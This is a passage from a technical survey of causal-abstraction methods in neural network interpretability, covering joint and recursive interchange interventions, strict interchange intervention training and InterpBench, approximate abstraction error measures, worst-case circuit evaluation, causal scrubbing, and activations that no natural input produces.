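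If $k$ sites in one layer together determine the output, the base can supply the value of one site, so we need to swap only the other $k - 1$. For example, three sites need only double swaps. This shortcut no longer works if the output also depends on something outside the sites, because the base then affects the output through that too.

### Three sites that each store the whole input

When there are three sites, swapping only one at a time can miss a very large fault. We made up the following network to illustrate this, and nobody has trained it.

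The input is three bits. The algorithm copies each bit into its own variable and outputs their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network has three sites, and each one stores the whole input. We read the first variable from bit 1 at site 1, the second from bit 2 at site 2, and the third from bit 3 at site 3. If at least two sites store the same input, the output stage outputs the parity of the three bits we read. Otherwise it outputs the opposite of that parity. The output is a fixed function of the nine stored bits, so one more hidden layer can compute it.

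On an ordinary input, all three sites store the same input and the output is correct. A swap from a single source involves only two inputs, the base and the source, so at least two of the three sites must store the same input and the output is again correct. All 192 single-variable swaps succeed, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The network would also pass if we copied two or three sites from the same source.

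With two sources, the three sites can store three different inputs. Suppose site 1 stores 110, site 2 stores 011 and site 3 keeps 000 from the base. The three bits we read are 1, 1 and 0, so the parity is 0, but the network outputs 1. Of the $8^3 = 512$ joint settings of the sites, the network is wrong on the $8 \times 7 \times 6 = 336$ where all three stored inputs differ and right on the other 176, so its joint accuracy is 34.4%.

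With the same design, joint accuracy falls further as the number of inputs grows, because three random inputs are then more likely to all differ. With 1,000 inputs, it would be 0.3%. Perfect results on single swaps therefore put no useful lower limit on joint accuracy. But this particular fault is easy to find by testing double swaps. With the original number of inputs, three random double swaps would miss it only 4% of the time.

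The network can go wrong because each site stores more than its variable. If each site stored only its own bit, correct answers on the eight ordinary inputs would guarantee correct answers after every joint swap, as in the handcrafted hierarchical equality network. Each site's two extra bits let the output stage detect that the sites came from different inputs. The extra bits alone don't cause a failure, because an output stage that read from each site only that site's own bit would be right on all 512 settings.

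Swapping site 1 between two inputs that have the same first bit, such as 000 and 011, doesn't reveal the extra bits, because the output correctly stays the same. To detect them, we have to swap the sites jointly or check directly what each site depends on.

Double swaps aren't always enough either. With four sites, a network could fail only when all four hold values from different inputs. A double swap involves at most three inputs, so the network would pass every double-swap test.

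Training probably wouldn't produce this parity trick by chance, but sites that can store more than their assigned variable are common. In the 2022 navigation experiment, Geiger and colleagues assigned 25 of the 75 activations above the noun in the command to each of the object's size, colour and shape. The network computes all three groups from the same command, so each could hold information about all three properties. Training swapped only one variable at a time, so the loss couldn't penalise an output stage that behaved differently when the three groups came from three different commands.

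### Several sources, and swaps inside swaps

To train on joint interventions, we draw a random set of variables $A$ and a source $s_j$ for each variable in it, and average

$$\mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, (s_j), A),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, (s_j), \Pi(A))\Big)$$

over bases, sets and sources. Here $H$ has to be the full algorithm instead of a reduced version with one variable. By the zero-loss proof, a loss of zero over every choice of base, set and sources means that the outputs agree on all joint swaps.

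Wu and colleagues demonstrate a two-source swap in GPT-2. The base is "The capital of Spain is", and the sources are "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". They copy the activations above "language" from the first source and those above "Italy" from the second. The combined prompt should be about the language of Italy, and "Italian" is among the model's top five completions. This is only one prompt, so it shows that such a swap can work but not how often it does.

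A recursive interchange intervention takes its replacement value from a run that already contains a swap. Geiger and colleagues (2025) define an ordinary interchange intervention as depth 0, and each further level takes its values from runs with swaps of the previous depth. Wu and colleagues use a recursive intervention to produce the same "Italian" completion. They first paste the activations for "language" into the run on "The capital of Italy is", then copy the later activations above "is" from that altered run into the run on the Spanish prompt.

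Recursive swaps test whether a change at one site has the right effect on another. In the earlier example, the algorithm's $A$ copies the input bit, $B$ copies $A$ and the output copies $B$, while the network's units $a$ and $b$ both copy the input directly. If we swap $A$ during the source run and then copy $B$ from that run into the base, the algorithm outputs the bit we gave to $A$. When we do the same with $a$ and $b$ in the network, changing $a$ does not affect $b$, so the network outputs the source's input bit. Half of these recursive swaps fail, although every ordinary swap at a single site passes.

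Joint swaps also catch that network, but they don't catch every fault of this kind. Suppose we replace $b$ with two units, the first copying $a$ and the second copying the input. If the two units match, the network outputs their shared bit. If they differ, it outputs the first unit's bit when the second unit matches the current input, and the opposite bit otherwise.

This network passes every swap, single or joint. After a swap at $a$, the second unit still matches the current input, so the output is correct. After a swap at $b$, the two units match each other. No ordinary input produces a mismatched pair, so only a recursive swap can copy one into a run on a different input, where it makes the output wrong. This happens for two of the eight combinations of base, source and inner source, or 25%.

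A recursive term in the loss would therefore train the connection between two sites, as well as the output's dependence on each. It would also make training slower, because the runs have to happen in order. An ordinary swap takes two runs and a depth-1 swap takes three, and the gradients have to pass back through all of them.

### Nodes that should have no effect

Joint and recursive swaps still leave out any activation that is not part of a site. Gupta and colleagues point out that such activations can affect the output even when the aligned ones behave correctly. Their example is a three-node network that should compute $3x + 2$, where only one node corresponds to a variable in the algorithm.

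For example, suppose the aligned node computes $3x + 2$, the other two compute $x$ and $-x$, and the output is the sum of all three. The other two cancel on every input. They still cancel when we swap the aligned node, because both keep their values from the base input, so the interchange loss is zero. But if we swap only the node that computes $x$, the output is no longer correct for the base input.

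The algorithm is still an exact abstraction of this network, since it correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on the aligned node. But the aligned node is not the only part of the network that matters. When researchers say they have found a circuit, they usually mean something like the claim that nothing outside it matters. Gupta and colleagues needed that claim to be true as well, because their networks were meant to have known circuits.

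Their method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds a strictness loss:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, U)\big)$$

Here $U$ is a node outside the alignment and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base. A swap at $U$ should not change the output, so the target is $y_b$. The original method updates the model's weights three times for each pair of inputs. The first update uses a swap of a random aligned variable, the second uses a swap of a random unaligned node, and the third trains on the base without a swap. The first and third losses have a weight of 1, and the second, the strictness loss, has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

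Most of the high-level models in *InterpBench*, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, come from Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformers. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and MLPs, which process each position separately. Tracr's networks usually have one or two heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues gave their own networks up to four, so that some heads had no role in the algorithm, and matched each Tracr head with a random head in the same layer. They trained these networks until both the IIA and its strict counterpart, the share of swaps at unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged, reached 100% on validation data.

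For comparison, they trained networks the same way but with the strictness weight set to zero. Nodes outside the circuit often had a large effect on these networks' output, even though the IIA was 100% on the validation data. With the strictness loss, on 15 of the 16 main tasks, at least three-quarters of the outside nodes had an effect that rounds to zero. The largest effect of any outside node was 9%, meaning 9% of swaps at that node gave a wrong output.

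Gupta and colleagues then used the 16 networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others and was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, a gradient-based method called EAP with integrated gradients. Earlier comparisons had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and one of the three methods it beat, partly because nobody knew the true circuits.

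Gupta and colleagues also measured GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, using a circuit proposed by other researchers. Swapping one node in the circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for nodes outside it. They left out the first layer's MLP, which the original circuit study had not examined, although swapping it changed the answer almost every time. In a strictly trained network for a simplified version of the task, swapping a circuit node changed the answer between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the node. They suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or have more redundancy. If so, swapping one node at a time would understate what each node does, because other nodes could make up for the change.

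### One node at a time, or all of them

The strictness loss in the main models swaps one unaligned node at a time, so it leaves the same gap as single-variable training. Gupta and colleagues tested for this by replacing every node outside the circuit at once with its average value. Some networks were unaffected, but others made many errors, even though replacing any one of these nodes had almost no effect:

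| What the network does | Largest effect of replacing one outside node | Errors after replacing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Labels tokens by emotion, using emojis | 0% | 0% |
| Abbreviates each token | 0% | 25.9% |
| Repeats tokens in a cascade | 0% | 35.9% |
| Copies its input | 1% | 36.8% |

Replacing all the outside nodes left an average accuracy of 86% over the 14 classification tasks. The errors are hard to explain as the sum of small individual effects. An effect that rounds to 0% is below 0.5%, so it would take more than 70 such nodes to reach 35.9%. With at most four heads and one MLP per layer, a network would need at least 14 layers to have that many nodes, and these networks are very small.

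Gupta and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that replacing many nodes at once can put the network in a state unlike any it normally reaches. An average may also be a value that no single input produces. Taking the values for all the outside nodes from one real source input would test the strictness loss more fairly, because those values would at least occur together. Still, the one-node results don't show that the outside nodes are irrelevant as a group.

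Results were worse on the two regression tasks, partly because the scoring is strict. One network outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", and an answer counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. Its accuracy fell to zero when all the outside nodes were replaced, although 84% of its answers were within 0.25 of the original ones. An error of 0.25 is still large, because the correct answer is always between 0 and 1.

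The strictness loss also allows an outside node to contribute a constant, because swapping one copy of the constant for another doesn't change the output. Setting the node to zero removes the constant, and this had much larger effects. In the other regression network, setting the median outside node to zero changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean their circuits are not entirely true, but add that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

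In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) speculate that a network might exploit the one-node loss through what they call backup behaviour. Two unused heads could both compute the same result as a head in the circuit, and a later MLP could compare the three results and ignore whichever one differed from the other two. Swapping one unused head would then have no effect, because the other would still agree with the circuit. This closely resembles the three-site network, which also behaves well as long as two of its sites agree.

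Their remedy is to swap each unaligned node independently with probability 50%. The two unused heads would then both be swapped a quarter of the time. Swapping all the unaligned nodes every time would miss the nodes that compute $x$ and $-x$, because they would still cancel. With random subsets, exactly one of those two nodes is swapped half the time, which the loss can detect.

Random subsets still rarely test the whole group. With ten unaligned nodes, a random draw swaps all ten together only once in 1,024 times on average. Someone who wants to claim that the unaligned nodes are irrelevant as a group should deliberately include a test that swaps them all.

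*InterpBench* later adopted random subsets for 69 new models, bringing the total to 86. Gupta and colleagues also followed Anders and Garriga-Alonso in adding the three losses together and making one update instead of three. They report strict accuracies mostly above 99.9% for the new models, with 99.6% for one that counts how often each token occurs.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also found that the earlier code measured IIA for only one node in each validation batch, so they averaged it over all the nodes instead. If the strict accuracy had the same problem, that might explain how a network could score 100% on validation and still have an outside node with a 9% effect. They also reviewed the first public set of models and found that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five of the cases the most robust, and called for research into whether IIT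 and SIIT do what they are meant to.

### Choosing subsets during training, and what it costs

We can also choose which aligned variables to intervene on by flipping a coin for each one. For the three-site network, half of all draws would swap two or three sites, and 65.6% of those would fail. About a third of the training examples would therefore reveal the fault, compared with none under single-variable training.

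With more variables, coin flips produce too few single swaps: 25% of draws with four variables, but only 1% with ten. By the transfer rule, if 1% of all draws fail, up to 4% of single swaps could fail with four variables, and all of them could fail with ten. It is safer to draw the number of variables to swap uniformly from 1 to $k$, and then choose which ones. The failure rate for swaps of any given size is then at most $k$ times the overall rate.

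Joint swaps needn't take much more computation. We can run a batch of inputs once, save the values at every site, and take all the sources from that batch. Each base then needs one further run, however many sources it uses, whereas running every source separately would take six runs for a swap with five sources. We have to keep the saved runs in memory because the gradients pass back through them. Recursive swaps can't use this shortcut in full because each one needs its own altered source run. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supporting complex interventions makes their library less efficient.

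Extra loss terms can also interfere with each other. In tests on four tasks, Gupta and colleagues got the best results on average when the strictness weight was half the other two. Lowering it reduced strict accuracy, and raising it reduced IIA. Results varied a lot between random seeds on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU, which is a long time for networks this small.

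Some swaps also need a target that the algorithm doesn't define. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained each network on several tasks and assigned one attention head to identify the current task. Swapping that head can send an input from one task to the algorithm for another, and that algorithm may have no rule for some of the input's tokens. They replaced those tokens with random valid ones, which gives the loss a target, but an arbitrary one. Zero loss on such swaps would show only that the network follows the same arbitrary choice.

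## How should the remaining error be read?

After training, a network usually still disagrees with the algorithm on some swaps. Approximate abstraction summarizes this disagreement as a single number, so networks that fail in very different ways can get the same number. The number depends on how we score each mismatch, how often we test each intervention, and whether we report the average or the worst case.

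### The choices behind the number

Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction in their 2025 paper by relaxing the condition for exact transformation. Instead of requiring the same state of the algorithm whether we translate before or after intervening, they score how well the two states match:

$$S_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

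The experimenter chooses a function Sim that takes two states of the algorithm and returns a numerical score, an intervention distribution $P$, and a statistic $S$, such as the mean, that summarises the scores. Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm an $\eta$-approximate abstraction if the summarised score is above a cutoff $\eta$. This makes sense when a higher score means a closer match. If Sim is a distance, the summarised score should be below the cutoff.

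Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the case where Sim is 1 if the final outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the mean. The interchange loss also uses the mean, but its score is a penalty such as cross-entropy. This loss doesn't quite fit the definition, because translating the network's output into an answer discards the probabilities that cross-entropy needs. We can fix this by letting the algorithm's output variable take probability distributions as values. The algorithm then always gives one answer a probability of 1.

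The definition also covers some methods that ignore the network's internals. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's measure of fit is an approximate abstraction score in which $P$ covers only ordinary inputs. So "approximate abstraction" means little until we know all three choices.

The paper's example is rounded addition. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. The map $\tau$ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. (The paper writes this with a % sign, which usually means the remainder.) For 14 + 17, adding first gives 31, which rounds down to 30, but rounding first gives 10 + 10 = 20. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and zero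 otherwise. The mean error is therefore 4.5, and the maximum is 10.

The median error is zero, and no single addition has an error of 4.5. If we score exact agreement instead of distance, the two models agree 55% of the time. Whether an error of 10 matters also depends on $P$. Such an error is negligible if the numbers are in the millions, but if they are all below ten, the high-level model always outputs zero.

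### Average error and worst-case error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use the maximum error in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. A high-level model is an approximate abstraction within $\alpha$ if the error is at most $\alpha$ for every permitted intervention and background condition. When $\alpha = 0$, the abstraction is exact. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also defines the overall error as the worst case over interventions.

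Several measures fall between the mean and the maximum error. If the background conditions have known probabilities, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern average over them and then take the worst intervention. They also define a version that ignores small errors and gives the probability of a large one. When a high-level intervention can be carried out in many ways at the low level, another version averages over those ways, weighted by their probability, and then takes the worst high-level intervention.

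In the conjunction network with its original weights, the base is the background condition and the source determines the intervention. If we swap $V_1$ with (True, False) as the source, the network is wrong on two of the four bases, and no other source for $V_1$ does worse. The other source with $x_1$ True, (True, True), fails on one base. The results for $V_2$ are the same with the roles of $x_1$ and $x_2$ reversed.

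| Statistic for the same 32 swaps | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Average over all swaps | 18.75% |
| Worst value of a variable, averaged over bases and sources | 37.5% |
| Worst source, averaged over bases | 50% |
| Worst single swap | 100% |

A drawback of the maximum error is that it can depend on an intervention nobody would ever make. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give the example of setting a room's temperature to 70°F. In principle, we could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a model of the room's average temperature would then make bad predictions. But a real heater with a fan spreads heat fairly evenly. They argue that the point of an abstraction is often to leave out such rare cases.

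The mean error is reasonable for comparing two training methods, or for estimating the total harm from many mistakes that are about equally harmful. But it's a poor basis for a guarantee, because a rare failure barely changes it, and someone who benefits from that failure may search for it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require an interpretation to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input but allow it to be less faithful on others. In that case, we could require a maximum error of zero on the critical inputs and use the mean for the rest.

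If each swap either passes or fails, the maximum shows only whether any swap fails, and a random sample is a bad way to find that out. When the score is continuous, we can estimate a high percentile instead. With 95% confidence, the largest of 299 independent scores is at least as high as the true 99th percentile, because all 299 would fall below it only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$).

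With more draws, we can use a score below the largest, which may be far above the percentile we want. With 1,049 draws, for example, the sixth-largest score is enough for the same confidence. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the general rule and calculates that 31,236 draws are enough to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence, if we allow a margin of 0.05 percentage points in the rank.

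### Worst cases in three published circuits

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used this approach on three circuits that other researchers had proposed. For each clean input, they replaced the contribution of every connection outside the circuit with its value on a corrupted input. If the circuit does the task on its own, this should barely affect the output. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full network's output probabilities and the circuit's, for every combination of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs.

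| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a Python docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete a date with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The mean and the maximum rank the circuits in the same order, so the worst cases were mainly useful for diagnosing errors. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs have the same corrupted input, a function with the parameters "file", "filename" and "files". On these pairs, the circuit tends to answer "file", even though the clean function has no such parameter. Some connections outside the circuit evidently matter for this input.

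The pattern is less clear for the naming task. One of the worst inputs is "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". GPT-2 small answers "Erica", but the circuit's top answer is "them" with most of the corrupted inputs on the list. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that other parts of the network become active when the object is romantic. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball.

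They also tried pairing inputs as the original studies did, so that a corrupted naming input had the same place and object as the clean one. The mean divergence fell, but extreme failures remained. The worst pair for the naming task was 15.47 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 5.57 when they mixed inputs freely.

For dates, the circuit's top answer matches the full network's in all ten worst pairs. If Sim measured agreement on the top answer, as IIA does, none of these pairs would count as a failure.

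The exact divergences may not be reliable. In two of the ten worst naming pairs, the circuit and the full network have the same top answer, yet the divergence is above 13. In the usual natural-log units, this would mean that the circuit gives that answer a probability of roughly one in 600,000. But GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens to choose from, so the circuit's top answer must have a probability of at least about one in 50,000. The printed answers come from a separate run, which may have differed from the run that produced the divergences.

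### Equal averages and different failures

Suppose three networks each have an IIA of 90% over all ordered pairs of inputs:

- One fails on pairs scattered at random.
- One fails whenever the base or the source is among a set of bad inputs, which make up 5.1% of all inputs.
- One fails whenever the base and source come from different groups, with 5.3% of inputs in the smaller group.

In the network with bad inputs, the algorithm predicts every swap that doesn't involve them. In the network with two groups, it predicts every swap within each group, and the failures suggest that the algorithm lacks a variable that distinguishes the groups. Scattered failures don't suggest a missing variable, and no large set of inputs is free of them. The average interchange loss can't distinguish these cases because it limits how many swaps fail but doesn't show which ones.

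*Bucketing the Good Apples* separates them using a graph that connects two inputs when swaps between them succeed in both directions. In a clique, every pair of inputs is connected, so the algorithm predicts every swap within the group. But finding the largest clique is computationally hard in general, and a single failed swap can disqualify an otherwise good group. The method therefore looks for quasi-cliques, which have at least 98% of the possible connections. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, adds inputs while the group still meets that threshold, and keeps the largest group it finds.

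The 98% is itself an average, so it can also hide a failure. If 100 inputs are all connected to each other and we add one that is connected to none of them, the density is still 98.02%. Because the search continues until it reaches the limit, the last few inputs added to a group may fit badly.

**A formula with an inactive branch.** Puyin, Tan and colleagues, who developed the method, first tested it on a logic task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to read six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and evaluate

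$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

where $o_1$ means $t_2 \neq t_4$, $o_2$ means $t_0 \neq t_5$, and $o_3$ means $t_1 = t_3$. They write $o_4$ for $o_1 \wedge o_2$. The network was right 99.7% of the time, and they dropped the inputs it got wrong.

They deliberately started with a crude algorithm whose only variable is the answer, $o_5$. Distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the activations to use as the site, found a nearly perfect site at the final position and a less accurate one earlier, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

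In the main group for this earlier site, $o_4$ is False for most inputs. When $o_4$ is False, the branch $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is inactive and the answer is $o_3$, so a site that stores only $o_3$ looks as if it stores the answer.

We can check whether this explains the 0.78. Suppose the site stores exactly $o_3$. After a swap, the network outputs True if $o_4$ is True on the base or $o_3$ is True on the source. The crude algorithm outputs the source's answer. The two differ only when the source's $o_3$ is False and $o_4$ differs between base and source. In this task $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each True half the time, so if they are independent, $o_4$ is True a quarter of the time. The failure rate is

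$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = \tfrac{3}{16} = 18.75\%$$

This gives an IIA of 81.25%, close to the observed value, so most of the remaining error probably comes from swaps between inputs with different values of $o_4$. (The 81.25% matches the conjunction network's IIA by coincidence.)

The group of inputs with $o_4$ True also has a high IIA, but this is much weaker evidence. The correct answer is True for every input in that group, so even swaps at a site with no effect would all give the correct output.

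Puyin, Tan and colleagues then added $o_4$ to the algorithm and repeated the process. They found a nearly perfect site for $o_4$ and an earlier, imperfect one. In the main group for the imperfect site, $o_1$ was always False, which led them to add $o_1$ and $o_2$. They conclude that the network computes the formula as written, not the equivalent $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$. However, they already knew which conditions made up the formula. Without that knowledge, it would be harder to recognise what the inputs in a group have in common.

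**Sentences in the middle of a list.** Their next test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and looks up the name there. They swapped the model's whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15.

24% of the pairs were connected. A pair is connected only if both swaps succeed, but an unconnected pair can still have one successful swap, so the IIA on these pairs is between 24% and 62%. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. The hypothesis did much worse on questions about the middle of the list, as earlier researchers had found by checking each position separately.

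A simple rule based on position generalised fairly well to new prompts, with an IIA of 90% in the group it selected and 81% of pairs connected. A classifier that used features of the model's activations did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs connected. This suggests that position doesn't fully determine where the hypothesis holds.

In the last test, Llama-3.1-8B had to complete sentences about the language people speak in a city. Puyin, Tan and colleagues trained a site that was meant to transfer the language from one city to another without changing other facts, such as the continent or the time zone. The IIA on new data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected. English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed groups with an IIA of about 98%, while the other cities had a very low IIA.

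Puyin, Tan and colleagues interpret this to mean that the site separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. The 98% is weak support even for that, because swaps between cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so a site with no effect would score just as well. The statement task doesn't have this problem, because its main group contains four different positions and most swaps between them should change the answer.

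Most hypotheses in these tests have a single variable. Puyin, Tan and colleagues warn that when several variables interact, errors may accumulate and large groups with a high IIA may be hard to find.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger combine several simple algorithms and learn which one to use for which inputs. On two toy tasks, a combination described a fine-tuned GPT-2 small more accurately than any one algorithm alone.

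They also found a trade-off between IIA and coverage, the share of inputs that the combination explains. A researcher can set a minimum IIA and look for the combination that meets it with the highest coverage. Reports of an IIA from this method should therefore include the coverage. If a combination covers 40% of the inputs and we swap activations only between those inputs, we test only 16% of all pairs.

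### When errors cancel

A different problem arises if we compare two averages, as causal scrubbing does, instead of averaging the differences. In this method, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, the researcher hypothesizes which part of the network computes which part of an algorithm. The method then replaces the activations of each part of the network with those from a random input on which the matching part of the algorithm has the same value. Separate paths through the network can use separate inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should do the task about as well as before, so the method compares the average task loss with and without the replacements.

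For the conjunction network, $h_1$ can come from any input with the same $x_1$, and $h_2$ from any input with the same $x_2$, so each input has four equally likely combinations. With the original weights, these replacements raise the average cross-entropy only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.497, but the network now answers (True, True) correctly in only one of that input's four combinations.

Part of the reason is that the scores for (True, True) are all close to the threshold, where cross-entropy changes little as an answer goes from right to wrong. Increases and decreases in the loss also cancel out. For the input (True, False), one combination raises the loss by 0.019, another lowers it by 0.019, and the other two leave it unchanged.

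Cancellation can hide much larger changes. Suppose a network gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong, and the replacements correct those 10 answers but spoil 10 others. The error rate is 10% both times, although 20 answers have changed. In general, for losses $\ell$ before and $\ell'$ after the replacements,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell'] - \mathbb{E}[\ell]\big| \leq \mathbb{E}\big[|\ell' - \ell|\big]$$

and the left side can be zero when the right side is large.

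The interchange loss avoids this problem because it compares each output with the algorithm's answer, and no penalty is negative. But the problem returns if someone treats a small gap between a network's interchange loss and its ordinary task loss as evidence of abstraction.

Chan and colleagues defend using averages by pointing out that part of a network's behaviour may be noise. A hypothesis that had to match every output would have to explain the noise as well. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation.

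This is a good reply if we want to know why a network's average loss is as low as it is, but it's less convincing if we want to predict individual outputs. We can test whether the differences are noise by choosing groups of inputs in advance and comparing the averages within each group. Noise should roughly cancel in every large group, but opposite faults on two kinds of input will show up if the groups separate those inputs.

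The remaining error also depends on the choice of replacements. Causal scrubbing, as Chan and colleagues first described it, makes only replacements that leave the algorithm's values unchanged. An "algorithm" that copies the whole input forward at every step allows no real replacements, so it always passes.

### Adding up errors across levels

Researchers may simplify a network in stages, first to a detailed algorithm and then to a simpler one. They would like to calculate the total error from the error at each stage.

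Suppose each swap is scored pass or fail. If the network agrees with the detailed algorithm on a swap, and the detailed algorithm agrees with the simple one, then the network agrees with the simple one. The failure rate between the network and the simple algorithm is therefore at most the sum of the failure rates for the other two comparisons. If those rates are 1% and 2%, it is at most 3%.

However, both rates have to refer to the same interventions. If the interventions on the simple algorithm correspond to only a twentieth of those we used to test the network against the detailed algorithm, then under the transfer rule the 1% error rate could be as high as 20% for the simple algorithm.

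Average losses don't add up like this, even on a single intervention. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives the example of a room whose temperature depends on two air conditioners. When both are at their highest setting, removing the influence of one from the model gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.22. Removing the influence of the other as well gives a divergence of 0.39 between the second model and the third. But the divergence between the first model and the third is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the two steps.

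The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest level, while the final model gives 1.2% by the paper's formulas (the paper prints 0.01%). Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large no matter how small the error in each of the two steps is.

Rischel and Weichwald recommend the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. It is based on how much one observation tells us, on average, about which of two models produced it. With this distance, the error of two steps together is never more than the sum of their errors. For the air conditioners, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the error of the two together is 0.37, below the sum of 0.42. Rischel and Weichwald define the error as the maximum over interventions, so it doesn't depend on how often we test each one.

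The total error can also depend on whether we abstract or approximate first. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern consider an exact abstraction combined with an approximation with error $\alpha$. The total error is at most $\alpha$ if we abstract first and then approximate the high-level model, but at most $k\alpha$ if we approximate the low-level model first, where $k$ is the largest factor by which translation to the high level can magnify a difference.

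For a neural network, $k$ can be very large, because a tiny change in a score can change the answer. For example, adding 0.001 to the original conjunction network's bias would correct all four of its tied swaps.

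## Can a network score perfectly without running the intended algorithm?

Yes, a network can pass every interchange intervention and still produce its ordinary answers without using the intended algorithm. If it passes on every pair, the formal causal abstraction relation holds, because that relation concerns only what happens under swaps. Testing more pairs doesn't show how the network processes an input when nothing is swapped.

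In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an intervention misleads us depends on the claim we use it to support. In their conference slides, they contrast finding "a computational pathway that does X" with finding "the computational pathway that does X". A perfect score is good evidence for the first but not for the second.

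### States that no input produces

A swap often puts a network in a state that no input could cause. Geiger and colleagues noted this in 2022 about the swap they used to train the conjunction network, which combines $h_1$ from (True, False) with $h_2$ from (False, True). No input gives both values. Ordinary inputs produce only four of the 16 combinations of hidden values, and 24 of the 32 interventions create one of the other 12. This is still true after the training update, so most of the network's 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) comes from states that never occur in ordinary use.

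Swaps can avoid creating new states only if the natural states include every combination of the swapped values, as Grant and colleagues prove for individual coordinates. The handcrafted hierarchical equality network meets this condition, since all 49 states of its first hidden layer occur on ordinary inputs. Trained networks probably won't. For example, if the natural states fill a disc, combining one coordinate from its rightmost point with the other from its top gives a point outside the disc, about 1.41 radii from the centre.

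Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models, using three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and swapping a subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS). In each case, the earth mover's distance (a form of the Wasserstein distance) from the natural activations was larger for the altered activations than for a comparison set of natural ones.

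**Harmless and harmful divergence.** Some of this divergence can't affect the output. If the next layer multiplies its input by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

then adding $v = (1, 1)$ to the input changes nothing, because $Wv = 0$. The vector $v$ is in the null-space of $W$, the set of changes that $W$ cancels out. Grant and colleagues consider such a change harmless to claims about what the layer computes as a whole. It could still mislead someone studying the contribution of a single weight, because the individual products do change.

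Their example of harmful divergence has three hidden units that can't go below zero. The network answers A if any of them is active. On natural class-A inputs, either the first or the second unit is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two class-B activations changes both answers to A. In one case the first unit produces the answer, as it could on a natural class-A input. In the other the third unit produces it, although that unit is inactive on every natural input. We can't tell from the output which unit produced the answer.

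When Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the answer no longer changes to A. They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the change. But both altered activations move to the same point, so the correction also removes the change that went through the first unit. An effect that disappears after this correction is therefore weak evidence of a hidden pathway.

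A harmful change can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the activation that uses the third unit gives class A when a context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Natural activations don't give class C until the value passes 1.25 (calculated from the printed weights; the paper gives 1). A test with only low context values would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null-space.

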